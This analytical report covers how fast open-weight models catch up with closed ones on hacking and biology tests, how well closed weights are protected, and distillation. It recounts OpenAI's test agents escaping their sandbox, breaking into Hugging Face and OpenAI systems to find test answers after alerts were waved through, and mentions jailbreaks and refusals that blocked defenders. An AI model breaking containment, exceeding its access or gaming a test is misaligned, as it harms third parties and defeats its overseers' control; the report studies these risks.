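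The same estimates show that any given level of general ability stays exclusive to closed models only briefly. Fable 5, the model that Lutnick's order took offline in June 2026, was released on 9 June. Raschka's figures imply that it scored below 337, since Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score. K3.1 Pro therefore overtook Fable 5 by 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. If Anthropic had finished training Fable 5 in mid-February, that level of ability was exclusive to closed models for at most about 262 days.

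A regulator can still order changes to a closed model, or its withdrawal, after open-weight models catch up with it, but by then people can download a model of similar general ability. An investigation that lasts a year, or a rule that gives developers a year to comply, will often take effect too late to control the level of ability that prompted it, even if it still controls the original model.

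## When do dangerous capabilities reach open weights?

The best open-weight models of 2026 were about as good at hacking as closed models four to seven months older. Outsiders have tested hacking more than any other dangerous capability, and there is less evidence on biological weapons. Open-weight models now beat human experts on written biology tests, but researchers know little about how much this would help someone trying to make a weapon.

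### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

UK AISI's July 2026 study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each covering one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI considers 18 feasible for a technical person with little security experience. Eight need an expert with more than ten years' experience, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

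On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all levels of difficulty. In the simulated attack it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. CAISI, using its own combination of hacking benchmarks, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. Epoch AI has since built a hacking index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports where GLM-5.3 stands on it.

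| Open-weight model | Tester | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several from January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Simulated attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined benchmarks | 4 months |
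| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

A Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks gives a similar figure of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Testing by CAISI also supports the longer lags in 2025. In November of that year, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then a new open-weight model, was worse at hacking than Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

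The gap therefore narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but it may have stopped narrowing. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026. If Epoch AI counts the gap from then, GLM-5.3 is about as capable as closed models were in February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump in April. AISI had warned that its July results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Epoch AI's finding dates from 16 October, so it does not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November.

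In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes the same pattern. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of Irregular's long challenges but did not solve any of them.

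AISI cannot tell whether such a model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. Clark suspects in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than their scores suggest. If the problem is carrying out long plans, ordinary progress on AI agents will make these models better hackers even if their developers never train them to hack.

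Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Lower prices let an attacker pay for longer attempts, which can be much more capable. The Decoder reports that when testers raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long they take a person. But repeated attempts do not make a cheap model dangerous if it stalls at the same step every time.

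AISI says its setup probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models' capabilities because it did not try to maximize their performance. It gives less weight to the simulated attack than to the short tasks because it has fewer simulated attack exercises. It also ran these models through outside hosts, so the real costs may differ from the advertised ones.

### From partial exploits to working ones

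UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets the fix and a vulnerable version of the software, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for partial progress, such as making the software crash. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

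Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. However, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take more work and more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half of the job.

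The two institutes call these results preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting let them run only some of their tests, and their overall hacking score for it rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found it harder to get the same results. Even small differences between test runs matter. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench earlier that month.

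Software developers often publish the code of a security fix before their users receive the update, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, each costing about $1,000 and requiring only one click from the victim. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes Kimi K3's failure to achieve code execution as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That was a fair reading in the summer, but the Firefox result is more worrying.

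In both tests the model had the fix to work from. Kimi K3 failed to complete an attack on Chrome's code, and three months later another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, succeeded against Firefox. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models, browsers and budgets differed. But GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind closed models on Epoch AI's index, so an open-weight model can be well behind the frontier and still be able to attack software that hundreds of millions of people use.

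### How much time did defenders have?

AISI calls the lag on a dangerous ability preparation time, and "The Last Ones" provides an example. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recalls that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, as AISI reported in April 2026. Kimi K3, which can also complete it, became available for download on 27 July. The preparation time was therefore:

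- 117 days if we count from 1 April
- 88 days if we count from 30 April

Defenders thus had about three to four months. That estimate depends on the start and end dates. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues estimate, the ability existed for about 162 days before anyone could download a model with it. However, only Anthropic could have used the first part of that time, and even in April only about 40 companies were to have access to Mythos. From 23 April, 95 days before the release of Kimi K3's weights, other defenders could use GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking ability.

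Someone could also argue that the preparation time had not ended by July, because Kimi K3 completed the attack only once in ten attempts. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 52% after seven attempts and 90% after 22. At $92 per attempt, twice AISI's figure for GLM-5.2, 22 attempts would cost about $2,000. The true success rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%. In a real network, a failed attempt might also alert the defenders, which the exercise does not simulate.

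Three to four months is enough time to install existing security updates, but not enough for a hospital or a water company to replace old equipment that no longer receives them. Such organisations would need to start replacing it before the first closed model has the ability.

The next period of preparation has already begun. AISI has built a harder exercise, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a setup mistake gave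 the model a head start.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will be able to do the same between April and July 2027, counting from AISI's report. This estimate is rough because the lag could grow after a jump this large.

### Biology and chemistry

The most detailed recent comparison of open-weight models in biology comes from a developer, Reflection AI. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam and 12 other open-weight models on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. In three of the four written tests, a model has to pick every correct statement from a list and gets no partial credit. In the fourth, World-Class Biology, the model writes its own answer, which other AI models grade.

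| Test | Human experts | Kimi K3 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology | 21.1% | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% (Beam) |

If anything, the comparison favors the experts, because the human score SecureBio reports is higher than the average or median expert's, except in virology. Even the worst of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test.

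These tests measure a model's knowledge of laboratory work, but not whether a person with the model's help could do the work, which also takes practice, equipment and materials. Reflection also ran two tests in which models used software tools for DNA design tasks. In one, three models succeeded in every attempt that counted. In the other, which is closer to misuse, Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%. Each test had only ten cases, and nobody checked the results in a laboratory.

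Reflection then tried to measure directly how much the models helped. It gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

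Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many scores of zero support this for typical novices. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much the models added to what people can find on the internet. It was also too small to show whether the score of 56 was a fluke or whether such a model greatly helps a small minority, perhaps a few in every ten or hundred people. That minority matters more than the average novice when the weapon could start a pandemic.

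Earlier trials did include such a comparison. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams with and without a language model produced attack plans of similar quality. The review finds mixed evidence on practical laboratory tasks and suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Reflection's trial did not include such people. The OpenAI result is also old, as GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is far weaker than the open-weight models of 2026.

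The evidence on chemical weapons is even weaker. Reflection used 408 public multiple-choice questions about chemical weapons knowledge. The 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The test has no human expert score for comparison and leaves out the most sensitive information, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

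### Have open models reached the level where closed developers added safeguards?

Closed developers have in effect set their own thresholds for danger by deciding when a model needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic first decided this in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues explain that a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in hacking in February 2026.

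| Closed model | Stronger safeguards or restrictions | Has an open-weight model reached a similar level? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025, for biology | Very probably, by June 2026 |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025, for biology | Probably, by June 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026, for hacking | Yes on short tasks, in June 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026, for hacking | Only in part, from July 2026 |

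The answer is clearest for GPT-5.3-Codex, because AISI tested it and GLM-5.2 on the same short tasks and found them about equal. An ability that OpenAI would offer only with special safeguards became available for download after four months. However, OpenAI's decision was a precaution, and GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks than on short tasks. Kimi K3 has matched Mythos Preview in completing "The Last Ones", but it does so less reliably than the best closed models and is much worse at writing exploits.

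The dates are less certain in biology because testers have published few direct comparisons of open-weight and closed models. OpenAI's researchers could not retrain gpt-oss to the High level in August 2025, and other open-weight models at the time had similar abilities, so open weights had probably not reached ChatGPT Agent's level by then. They had probably reached it by June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a review by the nonprofit SaferAI, which placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in both hacking and biology. GPT-5.5 came out nine months after ChatGPT Agent. If SaferAI is right, the lag in biology was at most 11 months.

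An open-weight model at this level doesn't necessarily enable novices to make weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not rule out the danger, and Reflection's small trial suggests that most novices still fail. But the developers of the open-weight models have not ruled out the danger either.

*Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* proposed a threshold before any open-weight model had clearly crossed it. It warned that a public model with expert-level ability in virology might enable inexpert people to engineer catastrophic weapons, and called it irresponsible to publish models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Open-weight models have since scored far above experts on written tests. Either the danger is already here or, more probably, written tests measure it poorly. A threshold based on such tests would have been easy to check but would have been reached too early.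 One based on how much a model helps people with practical laboratory work would be more meaningful, but testing it takes long and expensive trials.

### Do safeguards last?

Trained refusals are the main safeguard that comes with published weights, and evaluators have found that they vary a lot between models and kinds of request.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build an attack without giving a malicious reason. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests. These results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests that state a malicious purpose, which an attacker can leave out. Kimi K3's safeguards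 did not stop it from attempting attacks in UK AISI and CAISI's tests either.

In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models with 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Meta's small model Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. The top three are all from American companies, and they still answered at least 97% of harmless biology questions. A developer can therefore make an open-weight model much more cautious with little effect on ordinary users.

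Such refusals can deter a casual user, but people who have the weights can remove them. Tests of how often a model refuses therefore measure only the version its developer released, and a determined attacker may use one with the refusals removed.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be a longer-lasting safeguard, because the model lacks some of the knowledge. Reflection says it excluded material such as malware code when training Beam. For biology, Reflection describes only general filters in its report and promises more specific ones. Such omissions may have only a small effect on hacking ability, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

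Some developers have delayed publication instead. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company wanted time to test and strengthen the safeguards. People can remove those safeguards, so the delay's more lasting benefit was probably the warning it gave defenders, though two weeks adds little to a preparation time of three or four months.

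### The case that the added risk is small

Sceptics doubt that open weights make much difference, partly because few people own the hardware to run the largest models. Kimi K3 needs at least twenty 80-gigabyte chips, and even CAISI rented cloud servers to run GLM-5.2.

But people don't have to own the hardware to use a model. They can rent it, as CAISI did, or pay a company that hosts the model. By AISI's figures, a long attack attempt with GLM-5.2 costs less than $50. Running a model of a given ability also takes less hardware over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If this continues, someone could run a model with the general ability of Mythos Preview at home by the spring of 2027, though matching its hacking ability might take longer.

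The hardware argument is stronger for retraining a large model and for biological attacks, which require a laboratory as well as a model.

A second argument is that defenders gain too. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's test models broke into its network in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions.

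SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch AI's Firefox result supports him, since GLM-5.3 produced working attacks before users had received the fixes. Defenders could help by delivering fixes sooner after writing them, but many organisations are slow to install updates even when they have them. Open-weight models probably help well-staffed defenders a good deal and leave poorly staffed ones more exposed. Defenders can also get many of the same benefits from closed models, unless those models refuse legitimate security work, as they did for Hugging Face.

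The most important argument is that attackers already have other tools, including closed models they can trick. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An open-weight model adds less risk if a closed model of the same ability is easy to misuse. Still, the developer of a closed model can block such tricks once it learns of them, and Opus 4.7's refusals in SaferAI's tests show that some closed models are hard to misuse in the first place.

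Developers of open-weight models often rely on a narrower version of this argument, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry and hacking partly because comparable open-weight models were available. That is probably correct for Beam, which scored lower than Kimi K3 on most of the biology tests. But small additions can accumulate. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacking websites with known flaws, CAISI's results for successive open-weight models in 2025 were:

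| Model | Weights published | Score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 26.7% | |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0% | 9.3 points |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2% | 6.2 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5% | 8.3 points |

Each release added less than ten points, but together they nearly doubled the score in ten months. Comparing a new model with those available a year earlier would show more of the change.

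## How well are closed weights protected against theft and leaks?

No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, but outsiders know little about how well developers protect them. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models took control of parts of the company's research systems and then broke into another company, Hugging Face.

### Why weights are a special target

Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft. The copy is also worth nearly as much as the original. RAND (2024), the AI security study whose scale many developers and governments now use, focused on weights for this reason. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Stealing the weights spares a thief that expense, which stealing only the code and data would not. The thief would then need only computers to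 run the model and a description of its structure, which may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Large weight files take longer to steal, which helps defenders somewhat. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes. Copying a closed model of that size over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes about two weeks, which gives security staff far more time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, but such limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

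RAND adds that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weights file, so a developer can let them run the model through an interface that makes copying difficult. But customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, so the developer can't simply keep the weights on an isolated machine.

### RAND's security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skills, time and money. Each security level (SL) should stop the attacker in its row and all weaker ones.

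| Level | Attacker | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with general computer skills, several days and $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One security specialist, several weeks and $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten security professionals, several months and $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year and $10 million |
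| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion |

The study lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Some are familiar from other industries, such as stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws, tampering with a supplier's products, breaking into a building, and bribing or threatening staff. Others are specific to AI, such as attacks through the service that customers use. To reach a high level of security, a developer therefore has to vet its employees, guard its data centres and check what it buys, as well as improve its software.

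RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It included an attack method only if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for secret use, or if most of those who commented thought the method was likely to emerge. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the published scores are rough averages. The security levels are therefore a careful summary of expert opinion, but nobody has tested them by attacking a developer at each level.

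### Where do developers say they stand?

Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said the standard was meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers from stealing model weights. The company limited outgoing data, required two people to approve access to the weights, and restricted which programs could run on employees' computers.

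The standard did not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, or by about ten other groups with resources comparable to a state's. Eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders; the policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard was probably close to RAND's SL3 against outside criminals but lower against employees, although RAND puts both groups in the same class.

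Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These levels are targets, and SL2 would stop only a fairly weak attacker. xAI said in its August 2025 framework that its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing, which is similar to Anthropic's aim.

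All of these are the companies' own descriptions. Developers have some reason to keep the details private, since a full list of defences would help an attacker. But a regulator or customer who sees only a summary can't tell whether a company has implemented the measures, or whether those measures would work together.

Developers have begun to let outside experts examine their models and security incidents more closely. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings about the July incident, and hired the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to review how the models behaved. This work can uncover a great deal, but none of it publicly tests whether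 a criminal group or a state could copy the weights.

### Security that delays development

Better security takes time as well as money. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. One purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The other was to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developer intends. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making its models more capable to safety projects. Amodei said that the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

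*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay in training. The delay suggests that Anthropic did not think its present security was good enough for a more capable model. Delaying training protects the weights better than delaying release, because a thief can steal a finished model from the developer's computers before its release. Amodei wants a law that would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless security improves too.

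Other delays in 2026 were more about keeping models inside their test environments. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks, and OpenAI did so for two weeks, after their models acted without permission on outside computer systems. OpenAI (2026) accepted stricter controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". Many measures that contain models, such as isolated networks and limited passwords, also make weights harder to steal.

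### What has got out so far?

Two well-known leaks involved weights that a developer had already shared. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

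According to RAND, at least one of the Meta and Mistral leaks, and arguably both, involved one of the most capable models of its time. Both companies had given copies of the weights to outsiders, so a single recipient could make them public without anyone breaking in. Today's closed developers share weights with far fewer parties, mostly the cloud companies that host them. This makes the same kind of leak less likely, but a host's employees could still leak a model.

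In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files, mainly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The charges did not concern model weights, but the case shows that an employee of a company with strong security could take valuable material for months.

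Unauthorised use of a hosted model is much more common than theft of its weights. The forum members who got into Mythos in April 2026 did not get a copy of the model they could keep. Neither did a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which used stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on Microsoft's cloud and resold the access. Microsoft took legal action against the network, and could cancel the credentials and seize a website the network relied on.

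Unpublished weights have been stolen on a smaller scale. In October 2022 an intruder broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures, and files that included its image models soon circulated online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and none appears to have come to light since.

Aesop Academy (2026), in a summary of American accusations made against China in April, mentions unconfirmed claims that insiders copied weights and Chinese hosts stored them. It names no affected developer and gives no evidence that could be checked. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) officially accused six companies of distillation, which requires no access to weights.

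### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion is the most detailed public evidence of what an attacker can reach inside a frontier developer, although it was not an attempt to steal weights. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The AI agents looked elsewhere for the answers to the hard ones.

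The agents were supposed to work without open access to the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in a supplier's software, got online on 8 July and inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. OpenAI dates the main break-in to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

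Hugging Face at first reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later reported that its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also changed some private source code, though the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

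Hugging Face stores private models as well as public ones, so the agents might have been able to look for unpublished weights. Its investigators found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and had not affected other customers' models. Neither company has reported that the agents took any model's weights. One private file they downloaded from a user's account was 731 megabytes. Kimi K3's weights are about 2,000 times larger, so downloading a whole frontier model would have been much easier to spot.

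Agents also got further into OpenAI's systems than the company expected. On 19 July, in a separate part of the same testing programme, they gained administrator rights over a group of research machines. They also obtained access tokens linked to the service that manages OpenAI's secrets, such as passwords and encryption keys. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. It later moved copies of the research model from their original locations to restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys. These precautions suggest that the unreleased model's weights had been more widely accessible within the company than they are now.

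OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and tried to close the gaps, and testing resumed on 7 July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also describes these as missed warnings. In its first public statement, OpenAI emphasised that its own security team had discovered the activity, but by then Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its side.

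Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to read the attacker's commands because closed models' filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the material. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have such a model ready before an attack, but does not see the episode as an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A closed developer could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams wider access, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face.

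The intrusion is hard to match to one of RAND's levels. The agents started inside OpenAI's research environment, which an outside criminal would first have to get into, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that apply to its customers. But the agents were looking for test answers, whereas a thief could direct similar agents towards weights from the start.

It also exposes a problem with RAND's scale, which in 2024 defined attackers by how many people, months and dollars they had. AI agents can now do in days some of what used to take a skilled team much longer, so ten criminals with good models may be able to carry out attacks that once required a state agency. If so, a developer that leaves its defences unchanged will withstand fewer attackers each year. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of such agents soon and recommends several independent layers of defence.

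### How small risks add up

Even if each developer is fairly secure, the chance that at least one loses its weights can be substantial. Suppose that five developers each have a 3% chance of a theft every year. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has enough data to estimate the real one. Five developers over three years make 15 developer-years, so the formula for repeated hacking attempts gives the chance of at least one theft as

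1 − 0.97^15 ≈ 37%

A single developer would have only a 9% chance of a theft over the same three years. The result for all five depends heavily on the yearly figure:

| Yearly chance per developer | Chance of at least one theft among five developers in three years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 3% | 37% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 79% |

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a theft from one developer doesn't change the chance of a theft from another. That is unrealistic, because developers share suppliers. They rent computers from the same few cloud companies and use many of the same programs. The software that OpenAI's agents exploited came from JFrog, which also sells it to other companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three incidents with its own models to a mistake in an outside company's test environment. If several developers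 had used that environment in the same way, they could all have had the same problem.

To see what sharing does, suppose that two percentage points of each developer's 3% come from a common supplier, whose failure would expose all five at once. The other percentage point comes from each developer's own weaknesses. The chance of at least one theft in three years is now

1 − (0.98^3 × 0.99^15) ≈ 19%

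This is about half the earlier figure, but the expected number of thefts is almost unchanged because the thefts now tend to happen together. The chance that all five developers lose weights within the three years rises from about 1 in 200,000 to about 6%. A regulator who relies on the other developers to stay secure after one theft should worry more about the case where thefts happen together.

A thief who succeeds once can try the same method on other developers, but a theft that becomes known may prompt those developers to improve their defences. The risk can also change from year to year, as attackers get better tools and the weights become more valuable.

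A theft would not necessarily make the model public. A criminal might publish or sell the weights, whereas a state would probably keep them for its own use. The developer would lose control of a copy in either case, but only publication would give every other attacker access to the model. The 37% is therefore the chance that the "secured" part of the premise fails somewhere, and the chance that a model is stolen and then becomes generally available is lower.

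### What can we infer from the lack of reported thefts?

The public knows about the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because the people responsible posted the weights online. A thief who wants to use a model secretly has no reason to post its weights, and the developer may be slow to find out. Google discovered Ding's copying in December 2023, about a year and a half after it began. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a week after the main break-in ended, and only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

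A developer that discovers a breach may keep it secret. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024. Disclosure rules also leave gaps, since California requires developers to report stolen weights only when the theft has led to death or injury.

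How much silence should reassure us depends on how likely a theft is to become public. Let *t* be the chance of at least one theft before we consider the lack of reports, and *d* the chance that the public would have heard about it by now. The chance of a theft, given that nobody has reported one, is

t(1 − d) / (1 − td)

Starting from the illustrative 37% for *t*, the absence of public reports lowers the chance of theft to about 6% if the public would learn of 90% of such thefts, but only to about 29% if it would learn of 30%. The 90% rate is reasonable for thieves who publish the weights or demand a ransom. Even 30% may be too optimistic for a state that copies the weights and runs them in its own data centres.

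## Can a model's abilities get out without its weights?

A closed developer sells its model's answers, and another developer can train a new model on them. This is called distillation, and it passes on some of the original model's abilities without releasing its weights. In 2026, American developers and officials accused eight Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale without permission. The evidence that they did it is much stronger than the evidence of how much it helped them.

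### How one model learns from another

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In distillation, a training program adjusts a second model, the student, until its probabilities resemble those of the first, the teacher. It does so by making this sum as small as possible:

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A customer usually sees only the token the teacher picked, so p is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Each answer then carries less information, but the student can still learn a lot from many answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) warns that anyone with API access can reproduce a substantial part of a frontier model's capability for a fraction of its training cost.

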